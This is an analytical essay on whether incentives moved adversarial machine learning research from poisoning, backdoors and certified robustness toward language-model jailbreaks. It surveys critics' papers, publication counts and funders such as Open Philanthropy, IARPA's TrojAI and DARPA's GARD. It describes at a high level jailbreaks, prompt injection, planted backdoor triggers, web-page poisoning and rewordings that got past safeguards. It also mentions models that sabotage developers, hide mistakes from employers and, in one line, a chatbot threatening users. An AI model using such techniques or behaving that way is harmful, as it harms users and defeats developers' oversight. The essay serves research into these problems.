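In his 2022 slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini, who worked at Google and had spent years breaking other researchers' published defenses, compared the field unfavorably with image generation and cryptography. Image generators could by then produce a photo of a corgi riding a bike in Times Square. Cryptographers had taken less than six years to arrive at AES, a cipher he called "basically perfect". After more than six years, researchers in adversarial machine learning were still publishing "defenses that are broken by undergrads".

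Carlini's first explanation was that defenses are hard to build, but he added that this couldn't be the full explanation. He didn't spell out the rest, but he did ask about research on worst-case attacks, "Who even is the adversary here?" He wanted more work on attacks and defenses for practical systems. This supports the view that researchers followed real risks, since a leading figure was asking the field to move toward systems in use before most of it had turned to language models.

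Carlini was still pessimistic in about 2024, when he gave a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* to researchers who try to make AI systems behave as intended. He demonstrated an attack on a defense that had appeared that year at a leading security conference. In the paper's own test, attacking the classifier had, implausibly, made it more accurate. After Carlini changed one character of the code, the classifier, which was right 92 percent of the time on normal pictures, was right 5 percent of the time under attack. He said researchers had written over nine thousand papers in ten years on small changes to images and had made very limited progress. The best defenses had improved steadily up to 2020 and then leveled off.

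It is hard to argue that the field abandoned a productive line of research when it moved on from image classifiers, because many of the next thousand papers on them would probably have achieved as little as the first nine thousand. Certified robustness was an exception. The result that most surprised Carlini in 2022 was certified robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so one of the supposedly neglected subjects was making progress when attention shifted elsewhere.

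### What language models made harder

Defenses for image classifiers are convenient to test. Training a classifier involves calculating how to adjust the model's internal numbers so that it makes fewer mistakes, and an attacker can run the same calculation on the picture to find changes that cause more mistakes. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a new defense for a classifier worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model.

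Attacks on text are harder to search for automatically because a word can't change by a tiny amount, and nobody has a formula that scores an answer for harm. Rando, Zhang and colleagues give the fullest account of the consequences in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026), a revision of their 2025 paper. They point out that people still find stronger attacks by hand than programs find by searching, so a defense that survives an automated test may fail against a patient human attacker.

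Rando and colleagues list seven difficulties in three groups and mark which ones apply to each of six research areas. A problem can be hard to define because it is unclear what counts as success, what the attacker may do, or where the training data begin and end. It can be hard to solve because researchers can't search well for strong attacks or have no principle on which to build a defense. It can be hard to evaluate because harm and usefulness are difficult to measure or other researchers can't reproduce the result.

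| Research area | Difficulties, out of seven | Difficulties left unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning and backdoors | 7 | None |
| Jailbreaks | 6 | Delimiting the data |
| Prompt injection | 6 | Delimiting the data |
| Unlearning (making a model forget something) | 6 | Reproducing results |
| Models that resist harmful retraining | 5 | Delimiting the data, reproducing results |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a given item was in the training data) | 3 | Bounding the attacker, searching for attacks, principled defenses, measuring harm |

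Poisoning and backdoors are the only area with all seven difficulties, which gives researchers a reason unrelated to sponsors to avoid it. But the number of difficulties poorly predicts what they work on. Jailbreaks have six and still attract researchers, and if researchers simply avoided difficulty, they would have crowded into membership inference.

Part of the trouble is that the seven difficulties make the work hard to do well. According to Rando and colleagues, many automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A researcher can use such a judge to get an impressive attack success rate and publish it. Poor evaluation therefore makes jailbreak papers worse but not rarer, and it may make them more common, since a loose test is easy to pass. Rando and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows fairly directly from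 their complaint.

### The price of a poisoning experiment

Poisoning researchers can't easily avoid expensive training runs, because the runs are the experiment. Rando and colleagues call them infeasible for leading models. Suppose a run costs $2 million. Comparing a poisoned run with a clean one would cost $4 million, and running that comparison three times to check that the result wasn't luck would cost $12 million. Few university laboratories could pay for this.

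There are obstacles besides cost. Developers train a language model in several stages, and a later stage can overwrite what an attacker planted in an earlier one. The behavior an attacker wants to plant, such as giving harmful answers, is often what the developer trains the model to avoid. Developers also rarely publish their training data, so an outsider can't easily tell what an attacker could have altered.

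Rando and colleagues never say that poisoning research was neglected, and they don't compare the number of poisoning papers with the number on jailbreaks. Cost could explain any neglect, but it didn't stop everyone from doing this research. Rando, Carlini and their co-author Florian Tramèr had all worked on a 2024 study of poisoning during a language model's initial training.

Cost is also partly a funding issue, because a government or a company could pay for the training runs. If nobody did, it would be fair to say both that the experiments were too expensive and that sponsors failed to support them. That failure differs from the usual charge, which is that money for jailbreaks lured researchers away. If they were lured away, people who used to publish on poisoning should have switched to jailbreaks as the rewards grew, whereas if cost was the obstacle, they should have kept studying poisoning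 in small models and left the largest ones to the companies that train them.

### A harsher title in 2026

The paper's title in 2025 was *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. In the version that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published in 2026, the authors described the field as "Not Making Any Progress". They also changed "may fail" to "may be failing" in their warning that another decade of work might not produce meaningful progress.

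The argument itself barely changed. The table of difficulties and the passage on the cost of training runs are the same. The authors gave objections to their view a separate section, but they cite nothing published after 2025, so the stronger title doesn't come from newer evidence. The title also overstates their argument. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack in the average case, but say the worst case has barely improved.

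### Chasing scores on famous models

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) made a similar case to Rando and colleagues in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, at the same time and, they say, independently. They put more weight on which models are attacked, arguing that researchers care too much about getting the highest attack scores against companies' proprietary models and too little about results that others can reproduce on open ones.

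Their example is a 2023 attack that researchers developed on open models and that also worked on the largest proprietary ones. Some of the companies updated their models soon afterward, and the attack stopped working. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether the updates had made the models more robust or merely hidden the weakness. A paper reporting a high score against such a model may be out of date within weeks, and later researchers can't rerun the experiment because the old version is gone.

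Schwinn and colleagues are also pessimistic about outsiders checking defenses. When the field worked on image classifiers, researchers broke more than 50 defenses from leading conferences, which revealed how weak those defenses were. Schwinn and colleagues doubt that this will happen again, because the models are expensive to run, the automated attacks are inefficient, and many researchers will lack "the resources or incentive" to check other people's work. They promised to revisit their arguments a year or more after publication and invited supporters and critics to join in. The prediction about outside checks would be a good one to start with, since anyone can count the defenses that outsiders have broken.

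As a remedy, they suggest problems that are easier to score. One is to test whether an attack can make a model use slurs, because a program can spot a slur much more reliably than it can judge harm. Another is to train a model to hide a key and reveal it only in response to one predetermined input. The researcher then knows a solution exists and can see immediately whether an attack has found it.

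Rando's *Do not write that jailbreak paper* criticizes the pursuit of higher scores more bluntly. He compares jailbreak research to the ImageNet contest, in which teams competed for small improvements in labeling photographs. He says a typical paper slightly alters a known attack on a known model and reports a gain of 5 percent. His best evidence that these gains matter little is that researchers still test defenses with GCG, an early automated attack, rather than with its slightly improved successors.

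Of these critics, Rando comes closest to saying that there are too many jailbreak papers, and he attributes this to a publishing habit. Sponsors could still be causing that habit, because a prize for breaking a famous model also rewards a high score. But Rando doesn't claim this, and neither he nor Schwinn and colleagues tested whether papers that aim for high scores have more sponsorship than others.

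### A complaint from the opposite direction

In July 2025 a speaker at ICML criticized the field for being too remote from real attackers. In the abstract, ICML's *How (not) to hack AI?*, the speaker accepted that there is a place for studying the worst attacks that optimization can find, but objected that such work has "taken over a disproportionate part of the literature". The speaker was probably Ivan Evtimov, who had a slot in the schedule of *DIG-BUGS*, the workshop that Doan, Boenisch and colleagues organized. An undated biography, InfoconDB's *Ivan Evtimov*, lists him as a red teaming research scientist at Meta, a job that involves attacking the company's models to find their flaws.

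The speaker thought researchers had mostly ignored people who wear a chatbot down over a long conversation, although such people are very common. He also attributed some of the high attack success rates to benchmarks that don't match companies' current policies. For models that carry out tasks, he considered it more urgent to study whether they reveal private information they have been shown than whether they repeat their training data. The abstract contains no count of papers, so "disproportionate" is one practitioner's impression.

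Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to build better programs for finding attacks and to practice on artificial tasks where success is clear. The ICML speaker thinks the search for optimized attacks already takes up too much of the literature. Following either critic's advice would make the field look worse to the other, so informed people who agree that priorities are wrong can still measure the damage differently. They also differ on what has suffered, with the speaker worried about long conversations and Schwinn and colleagues about reproducible results. Neither argues that work on jailbreaks displaced work on poisoning.

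### The replies that the critics print

Both position papers include objections to their own arguments. The main one in Rando and colleagues is the familiar reply about real security. On this view, researchers could have invented tidy exercises for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a fixed number of added words, and compared attacks as neatly as they once compared small changes to pixels. They mostly chose to study attackers without artificial limits because real attackers don't have them.

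This explains well why research moved to chatbots, but less well why so much of it went to jailbreaks. Someone who poisons a model by planting false data on a website that its developers will copy is also a real attacker. To explain the focus on jailbreaks, a defender of this view would have to add that poisoning was less urgent or too expensive to study, which brings the argument back to incident records and cost.

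Schwinn and colleagues give an example that supports studying real products. People found that simple rewordings of a forbidden request got past most of the leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. A laboratory that worked only on hidden keys and lists of slurs would probably have missed it. Schwinn and colleagues also concede that models improve so quickly that a carefully scoped result may soon be obsolete, and that academics working on open models may rediscover mistakes that companies already know about.

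Another objection is that companies can make models safe enough by stacking several imperfect defenses. Rando and colleagues accept that this has protected users, but they worry that outsiders can't examine the combined defenses properly. A company with millions of users could reasonably put more weight on immediate protection, and less on understanding, than they do.

Rando's blog post considers the argument that even the dullest jailbreak papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but thinks the same people could do more good on other problems. The argument is strongest if the people writing these papers were new to the field rather than former poisoning researchers.

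### The causes they name and who employs them

| Critic | Cause named | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini, 2022 slides | Difficulty, plus something he leaves open | Google |
| Rando and colleagues | Difficulty, computing cost, weak evaluation | Anthropic (Rando, Carlini) and ETH Zurich (Zhang, Tramèr) in the 2026 version |
| Rando, on jailbreak papers | Publishing for small gains in score | Anthropic by 2026 |
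| Schwinn and colleagues | Pursuit of benchmark scores, computing cost, the appeal of famous models | Technical University of Munich, Mila, Université de Montréal, MIT |
| ICML speaker | None in the abstract | Meta, if the speaker was Evtimov |

None of these critics names grants, bounties or hiring as a cause. That is only weak evidence that money didn't matter, because most of them were writing about technical problems and had no reason to discuss it. Schwinn and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't mean to critique the role of industry. An employee of Anthropic or Meta might also hesitate to blame industry money in public, though nothing in these papers suggests that anyone held back.

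Schwinn and colleagues do discuss commercial interests, but they treat academic independence as a strength the field already has. They say that companies selling models have to balance robustness against usefulness, and that safety startups may have a financial interest in their own defenses, but that academics have the freedom and the incentive to test both the models and the defenses. They also want companies to offer researchers stable versions of their models, along with incentives to use them. This would make results easier to reproduce, but it would also give companies more influence over what academics study, a risk Schwinn and colleagues don't discuss.

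The critics' agreement is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they know one another's work well. Carlini co-wrote the paper by Rando and colleagues. Rando thanks Carlini, Tramèr and Stephen Casper for comments on his blog post, and Casper co-wrote the paper by Schwinn and colleagues. Evtimov co-wrote the 2024 poisoning study with Rando, Carlini and Tramèr. They may well be right about difficulty and cost, but they are closer to one group of experts than to five independent sources.

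The careers of Rando and Carlini bear on the claim about jobs. Both had published on poisoning, and Rando had told his colleagues to stop writing routine jailbreak papers, yet by 2026 both worked for Anthropic, which sells language models. Anthropic evidently didn't hire only jailbreak specialists. But its hiring of two well-known researchers doesn't show what companies look for in new graduates, who have no reputation yet and have to choose a topic with the job market in mind.

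## Counts of published papers by topic

Carlini, Rando and the other critics judged the field's priorities from experience, without counting the papers on each kind of attack. Other researchers have counted papers, though usually to answer a different question. Their counts show that research on language model security grew very quickly after 2022 and that jailbreaks became one of its biggest topics. The counts provide much weaker evidence of a decline in work on poisoning and backdoors.

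### Jailbreaks and backdoors in one survey

*Safety at Scale* (2025) surveys attacks on large models, including language models, image generators and image recognition systems, and defenses against those attacks. Its authors searched by keyword for each type of model and threat, then manually removed papers that were not technical or not about safety. One version covers 390 papers and a later one 574. Jailbreaks, evasion and backdoors were the most studied attacks, and about 60 percent of the papers were on attacks rather than defenses. The survey describes a surge of work since 2023, following the release of ChatGPT.

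The survey's 390-paper version lists its papers under headings, so anyone can count them. These totals leave out papers on agents, which the survey doesn't divide by type of attack.

| Type of attack | Language models: attack papers | Language models: defense papers | All models: attack papers | All models: defense papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 25 | 12 | 48 | 44 |
| Backdoors and poisoning | 20 | 14 | 51 | 32 |
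| Evasion | 10 | 3 | 69 | 39 |
| Prompt injection | 11 | 5 | 13 | 5 |

For language models, there are 37 papers on jailbreaks and 34 on backdoors and poisoning. Across all models, the counts are 92 and 83, but 22 of the 92 are about making image generators forget a concept, which many people wouldn't consider jailbreak research. If researchers had abandoned poisoning and backdoors for jailbreaks, the gap should be wider.

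These totals are an imperfect measure of how much work each topic received. The survey used a separate search for each threat, and people who want a comprehensive survey have a reason to look harder for papers on a small topic. The totals also combine several years, so they don't show whether the 20 papers on backdoor attacks were part of a rise or a decline. The survey has no heading for certified robustness, so it can't show what happened to that subject.

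Its table of evasion attacks on vision transformers, a widely used design for image recognition, lists six from 2022, three from 2023 and seven from 2024. The sample is small, but researchers evidently kept trying to fool image classifiers after ChatGPT came out.

Jailbreaks look more dominant in *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Singh and Gupta, 2026), which maps which keywords appeared together in 410 publications on the security of language models. Jailbreaks and other attacks through the prompt were central, and Singh and Gupta credit them with driving the rapid growth in work after 2023. Data leakage and membership inference were niche topics by comparison. But a central keyword is one that appears alongside many others, not necessarily the one with the most papers. The sample also contains only work on language models and, although the eligibility period began in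 2021, no eligible papers from that year, so it can't show what researchers had been doing before.

Research on robots may be moving the other way. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) covers robots and other machines that act in the physical world under the control of large models. Its authors describe a shift from jailbreaks of the language model that plans a robot's actions toward robustness, safe actions and backdoors in models that control the robot directly. By mid-August 2026, they had collected 21 attack papers from 2025 and 30 from 2026. The area is small and young, but jailbreaks seem to have brought in people who then took up backdoors.

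### Attack papers against defense papers

Zhang made a more elaborate count, but divided the papers into attacks and defenses instead of by type of attack. Zhang labeled by hand the works cited in 16 systematization papers, which are long reviews that organize the research on a fairly mature subject. Removing duplicates left 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers for each defense paper. Zhang also looked at ordinary surveys, and the 15 for which Zhang computed a ratio averaged 2.15 attack papers for each defense paper.

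The second figure is higher partly because it is an average of ratios. For example, if one survey has five attacks per defense and another has five defenses per attack, their ratios of 5 and 0.2 average to 2.6, even though the two surveys combined might have equal numbers of attacks and defenses. Adding up the papers in Zhang's 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defenses, or about 1.7 to 1.

Zhang's results also depend heavily on which reviews are in the sample. A review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, while a review of certified robustness cites 19 and 162. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 reviews add up to 787 attacks and 563 defenses. Leaving out the black-box review makes the totals nearly even, at 615 and 558, while leaving out the certified robustness review instead makes them almost two to one, at 768 and 401. Counts can differ even between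 surveys of the same subject. One 2026 survey of jailbreaking covers 25 attacks and 31 defenses, and another covers 41 attacks and 8 defenses.

Zhang labeled the papers by hand, which adds some uncertainty. Zhang chose each label from the paper's title and the review's description, and read the abstract if the label was still unclear. Zhang labeled papers with both an attack and a defense by their main contribution, and excluded benchmarks, surveys, and papers with no clear main contribution. Some labels depend on point of view. Zhang counts methods for hiding a face from recognition software as attacks because they defeat a system, but a protester who uses one would probably call it a defense.

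The numbers of attack and defense papers were about equal until 2015, diverged around 2016, and were furthest apart in 2021. Sponsors of jailbreak research can't have caused a gap that was widest before ChatGPT came out. The gap appears to narrow after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to citation lag, the delay between a paper's publication and its appearance in other papers' references. A review published in 2024 can cite most of the important work from 2019 but very little from 2024, and 11 of the 16 reviews came out in 2024 or earlier. The sample therefore contains little research on language models and can't show whether the gap really narrowed or widened after 2022.

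### Why attacks might outnumber defenses

Zhang's explanations for the gap mostly concern how researchers judge one another's work. An attack counts as new if it breaks something nobody has broken before, so every new language model gives attackers a fresh target. An attack also has to work only once, under conditions the attacker chooses, whereas reviewers expect a defense to survive many kinds of attack without making the model much less useful. For instance, attacks that recover private training data from the updates a model's users send back do best when each update comes from a single example, but defenses have to work in more realistic conditions.

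Zhang thinks reputation matters too. People treat a new attack as a discovery about how models work, even if the weakness later disappears, but see a defense as a temporary repair that someone will eventually break. Defenses can also cost more. A researcher can extract a model's secrets by measuring a chip with fairly accessible equipment, while protecting the chip may require a new design. The shortage of defenses may also look worse than it is because companies keep some of them private.

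None of these explanations requires a sponsor, and Zhang didn't test them against one another. The best evidence that reviewers' habits matter comes from comparing conferences. In Zhang's sample, security conferences and journals published 2.1 attack papers for each defense paper, and AI venues published 1.12. Four of the leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) published more defenses than attacks, while the main computer vision conferences leaned strongly toward attacks. One of these, ECCV, had a ratio of 17 to 1, though that could be based on as few as 18 papers. Anyone who attributes the surplus of attacks to sponsors has to explain why they affected some conferences so much more than others. Differences in reviewing are a simpler explanation, although conferences also attract papers on different subjects.

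Zhang also considers the objection that the field lacks usable defenses more than it lacks defense papers. Many published defenses slow a system down or are hard to install, so organizations don't adopt them. Zhang partly accepts this and concludes that incentives should also reward the engineering that turns a published defense into real protection. If the objection is right, a count of papers is an even poorer measure of how well the field is doing.

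The surplus of attacks is also not universal. The review of robots and similar machines found 58 attack papers and 61 defense papers.

Zhang's ratio of attacks to defenses isn't evidence for or against the complaint that researchers have neglected other subjects for jailbreaks, because it doesn't measure that shift. Suppose one laboratory stops working on certified robustness to write jailbreak attacks, and another stops working on poisoning attacks to build filters that catch jailbreaks. Both have left a supposedly neglected subject for jailbreaks, but the first move raises the ratio and the second lowers it, so the ratio might not change. Zhang's sample even includes a review of jailbreak filters that cites more defenses than attacks, 58 to 35.

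### What the leading companies published

If companies had pulled academics toward jailbreaks, one might expect the companies' own researchers to have published a lot on the topic. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included papers from the companies' websites, and papers from a preprint server if the first author worked at one of the companies. They put each paper in the single category that fitted it best.

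Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving how models learn from human feedback, 19 about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 10 about robustness and 9 about evaluating models for dangerous abilities. The remaining 11 fell into five smaller categories. Robustness here covers jailbreaks and accidents, such as a driverless car failing to recognize an unusual stop sign, so jailbreak papers were probably a small part of the total. There was no category for poisoning or backdoors.

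These counts cover the early years of the boom, and they don't settle what research companies wanted from outsiders. A company that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks might publish few jailbreak papers of its own. Delaney and colleagues also warn that companies are especially likely to keep robustness research private, because publishing it could help attackers. The counts are also small enough for mistakes to matter. An earlier version wrongly excluded some relevant papers because of an error in the code, which Delaney and colleagues corrected.

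Delaney and colleagues also asked which subjects companies had commercial reasons to study. They judged the reasons fairly strong for robustness, because customers need reliable models for high-stakes work and a chatbot that threatens its users embarrasses its owner, as Microsoft found when it launched Bing Chat. The reasons were weak for "safety by design", the category closest to certified robustness because it includes formal proofs that a system will behave in a certain way. It had two papers, and they expect it to progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics take it up. Their prediction fits the model by Aghion and colleagues, in which companies leave early-stage research to universities.

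### Counts of whole conferences

*Four decades of security and privacy research* (Demir, Böttger and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 13,134 full papers from 11 security conferences between 1980 and 2023. Because it starts from whole conferences, its count, unlike Zhang's, doesn't depend on what reviewers chose to cite. A program grouped papers with similar titles and abstracts into 100 topics, and the topic fitted the paper in about 85 percent of the cases the researchers checked by hand.

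Papers on topics related to machine learning security rose from 68 in 2020 to 173 in 2023, when they made up about 11 percent of all the papers and were the leading area of research. Much of this growth must have come before the turn to jailbreaks, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and many of the 2023 papers would already have been under way. So the field was already growing fast before sponsors supposedly diverted it.

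Demir and colleagues can't show how research on poisoning, backdoors or jailbreaks changed, because none of these is among the 100 topics. One topic covers attacks on neural networks in general, and others cover attacks on language processing, membership inference, voice-controlled systems and federated learning, in which many devices train a model together. The program presumably put poisoning papers into one of these topics, where nobody can tell them apart from the other papers.

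In their discussion, they argue that blockchain became a popular topic in security research because researchers were competing for things like grants and prestige, even though it had never mattered much outside cryptocurrencies. This is close to the charge against jailbreak research, but they didn't test it. They left money out of their analysis because departments rarely disclose their budgets and grant proposals aren't public, and they name the influence of funding bodies as a subject for future work. The charge is also easier to make against blockchain research than against jailbreak research, since hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots.

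*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) extends the count to 2025, covering 69,290 papers from the main programs of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4 percent in 2025 (about 1,290). The share of safety papers on robustness, defenses, controlling what models can do or describing threats rose from 18 to 60 percent.

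These figures are hard to use for adversarial machine learning because Silva and Oduro classify research on securing highly capable models as safety, but research on robustness in narrower models as reliability. A researcher who switched from protecting image classifiers to protecting chatbots would therefore have moved from reliability to safety while doing much the same kind of work. Some of the growth in safety research could come from such researchers, and some from newcomers.

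Silva and Oduro discuss a different shift, arguing that political and monetary influence helped AI safety overshadow AI ethics, and that harms to Black people in particular fell outside what counts as safety. The count records the papers' topics but not their funding, so it can show that safety overtook ethics but not that money was the reason.

### Falling shares and rising numbers

Silva and Oduro's figures also show that a topic's share of papers can fall while the number of papers on it rises. Interpretability fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025, but the number of interpretability papers rose from about 19 to about 420 because the total number of safety papers grew so much.

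The same thing could have happened to backdoors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers publish 300 papers on backdoors and none on jailbreaks in one year, then 400 on backdoors and 600 on jailbreaks a few years later. Backdoors have fallen from 100 percent of the total to 40 percent, even though the number of backdoor papers has grown by a third. A critic and a defender could therefore each cite an accurate figure to support their side.

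Backdoor research may still have lost papers to jailbreaks despite the rise from 300 to 400. Silva and Oduro's ten conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so a topic that grew at the same rate would have almost tripled. The 300 backdoor papers would have become about 870, which is 470 more than 400. Jailbreaks took those 470 papers only if the researchers who wrote about jailbreaks would otherwise have studied backdoors. If not, the slow growth needs another explanation, such as the cost of training runs.

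### A count that would settle whether output shifted

None of these counts tracks poisoning, backdoors, jailbreaks and robustness theory over time in a single sample, so they only partly support the first condition for distortion, that research output shifted. There is good evidence that work on language models grew and that jailbreaks were a large part of it, but no good measure of how the other three subjects changed.

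A better count would include every paper from a fixed set of machine learning and security conferences, from about 2016 to the present. Starting in 2016 would show how fast each subject was growing before ChatGPT. Including both kinds of conference would keep a subject from appearing to decline when its papers had only moved from one kind to the other. Preprints would need a separate count because they appear months earlier and haven't been through a selection process.

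Each paper should be able to carry several labels. For example, a study that poisons a model's training data so that a trigger makes the model answer any forbidden request is about poisoning, backdoors and jailbreaks. Silva and Oduro's rule of one class per paper would force a choice among these topics, and that choice would partly determine the counts. Separate labels should also record the kind of model attacked, whether the paper presents an attack or a defense, and whether it proves a guarantee. Readers could then see whether backdoor research had declined or had moved from image classifiers to language models.

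Labeling tens of thousands of papers probably requires a program, and small errors can distort the count for a rare topic. Suppose 200 of 10,000 papers are about poisoning, and the program finds 90 percent of them but wrongly adds 2 percent of the others. It counts 180 poisoning papers and 196 unrelated ones, for a total of 376. Now suppose the conferences triple in size while the number of poisoning papers stays at 200. The program still counts 180 poisoning papers but adds 596 unrelated ones, for a total of 776, so poisoning research appears to have doubled when it hasn't grown. The people running the count would need to check samples from each year by hand and correct the totals for the errors they found.

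Tracking individual researchers would be the most valuable addition to these counts. One could list everyone who published on poisoning, backdoors or certified robustness before 2023 and see what they published next, then check what people who wrote jailbreak papers had worked on earlier. In the security conferences that Demir and colleagues studied, 288 authors switched to a topic that was the most popular in at least one year, and 271 newcomers started with one. If jailbreak research recruited people in similar proportions, about half of its authors would have come from other topics within security, and only some of those from poisoning or backdoors. Grant records could help show whether the people who switched had been paid to do so.

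## What funders, bounties and employers asked for

Sponsors of AI security research publish what they want to pay for. The main funders have at some point asked for work on poisoning, backdoors and robustness theory as well as jailbreaks, but often on terms that suited only part of the research on each.

### A call that favored jailbreaks and backdoors alike

One of the largest calls came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. According to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), the foundation expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of technical AI safety, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. Applications were due by April 15, 2025.

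Foundation staff marked eight of the 21 areas as favorites, including four of the five grouped under adversarial machine learning. Those four were jailbreaks, backdoors, alternatives to adversarial training (training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them), and tests of whether safeguards would hold if a model were trying to sabotage its developers.

The favored topics were narrower than their names suggest. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide for applicants, asked for inputs that make a model competently pursue a forbidden goal, preferably over several steps. The foundation cared more about inputs that trigger this behavior by accident than ones in which someone asks for harm, and described its interest as safety more than security. A new phrasing that gets a chatbot to answer forbidden questions would have been a weak fit, while a study of whether an office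 assistant ever hides its mistakes from its employer when nobody has told it to would have been a better one.

For the backdoor topic, Open Philanthropy compared testing a model with a planted backdoor to a "challenge trial", in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. Researchers plant the bad behavior, then check whether the usual safety training removes it or a monitor catches it. If these methods fail on a backdoor that researchers know about, they may also fail on a model that has developed bad goals on its own.

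Someone worried about a hostile poisoner has different questions, such as how many web pages an attacker would need to control and whether the developer could filter out the poison before training. Open Philanthropy listed model poisoning among its concerns, but it wanted researchers to assume that the attacker could change the model's weights at will. Studies of attackers with limited access, such as people who can only mislabel some of the human feedback used in training, had low priority or might be out of scope. So the foundation favored research on backdoors but gave little priority to research on attackers who put false data on websites.

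No topic covered certified robustness. The closest was a group called "trust from first principles", which included the theory of why models generalize well or badly and a favorite topic, estimating the chance of very rare misbehavior from a model's internal structure. Projects also had to study language models or offer insights that might transfer to them, which probably ruled out most proofs about image classifiers.

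Open Philanthropy said that its list leaned toward areas its evaluators already knew and wasn't meant to objectively identify the most important research. A foundation that funds what its staff understand can unintentionally steer a field, but this one would have steered researchers toward backdoors as well as jailbreaks.

The call was also designed to attract newcomers. The foundation invited applications from people who had barely thought about the topics, and offered start-up money to new faculty members, who have less earlier work to abandon than established professors. The offer was less tempting to established professors than its maximum suggests, because a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million grant is worth $500,000 in expected funding, far below the roughly $4 million in Myers's estimate from medicine.

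### Government money for backdoors

US intelligence agencies were paying for research on backdoors, also called Trojans, well before ChatGPT. IARPA, which funds research for them, introduced its TrojAI program to possible contractors in February 2019. According to IARPA's *TrojAI*, the four main contractors were ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that work began in 2020, IARPA extended the program in 2022, and the last rounds of testing took place in 2024.

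The program worked as a series of contests. The testers, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, trained models and planted backdoors in some of them. Contractors then wrote software to pick out the altered models, and the testers ran it on models the contractors had never seen. A public leaderboard showed the results. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds covered question answering, game-playing agents, malware detection and, after Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers, language models. The extension added contests in removing backdoors.

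In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean models from models with backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and was close to random guessing in the worst case. This is a serious gap because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

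TrojAI is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody would pay for backdoor research, but it didn't cover everything that critics say was neglected. Its initial scope excluded finding poisoned data in a training set, because IARPA was thinking of agencies that receive finished models from others. Reese and colleagues also list models with more than seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) among the gaps, a category that includes the leading language models.

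IARPA released its datasets and opened the leaderboard to outsiders. Researchers around the world used the data, but Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped for more engagement. Free data and a public leaderboard weren't enough to draw many researchers to backdoors. Jailbreaks have drawn many with much the same incentives, which suggests that the fame of the target or how little the work requires matters too.

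### Government money for robustness theory

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called for work on robustness at about the same time. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), published that February, described a planned 48-month program whose first objective was a theoretical foundation for defending machine learning. DARPA wanted defenses that would work against whole classes of attack, and it required every contractor to work on still images and on audio, video or both. The call also covered data poisoning.

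DARPA also ruled out paying contractors to develop new attacks and told them to test their defenses against published ones. It didn't explain this rule in the call, but in the introduction it described the field much as Zhang did seven years later, with attacks multiplying and researchers growing pessimistic because defenses seemed harder to design. So at least one major sponsor was pushing against the surplus of attack papers.

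Intel (2020) announced in April that it and Georgia Tech would lead one of the teams in DARPA's GARD program for four years. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, then nothing for fiscal 2025 because the work was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Others are public, including a platform for testing defenses and a dataset of printed patches that fool object detectors, according to DARPA's *GARD*.

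Two programs that supported work on backdoors and robustness theory wound down in 2024, just as sponsors were starting to offer rewards for universal jailbreaks. A critic could argue that researchers turned to jailbreaks because their contracts had ended and they needed a new sponsor. This is a better case than the usual one, that jailbreak money lured them away.

The dates fit the critic's claim, but they don't show that anyone chose jailbreaks over the older subjects. GARD ran for its planned four years. Reese and colleagues thought TrojAI was ending too soon, but they expected other DARPA and IARPA programs to continue the work. Their appendix lists the program's publications, so someone could check what the researchers who wrote them studied after 2024. If many moved to jailbreaks while researchers with other funding stayed with backdoors, that would support the critic's claim.

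### The British grants

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has run two relevant funds. It advertised one, the Challenge Fund, on March 5, 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 (Contracts Finder, 2025). The UK government put the total at £5 million, enough for at least 25 projects. My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four priority areas: safeguards, control, alignment (making AI systems act as intended) and the resilience of society. The institute justified the fund partly by pointing to people who try to get around safeguards, so jailbreak research fits it easily.

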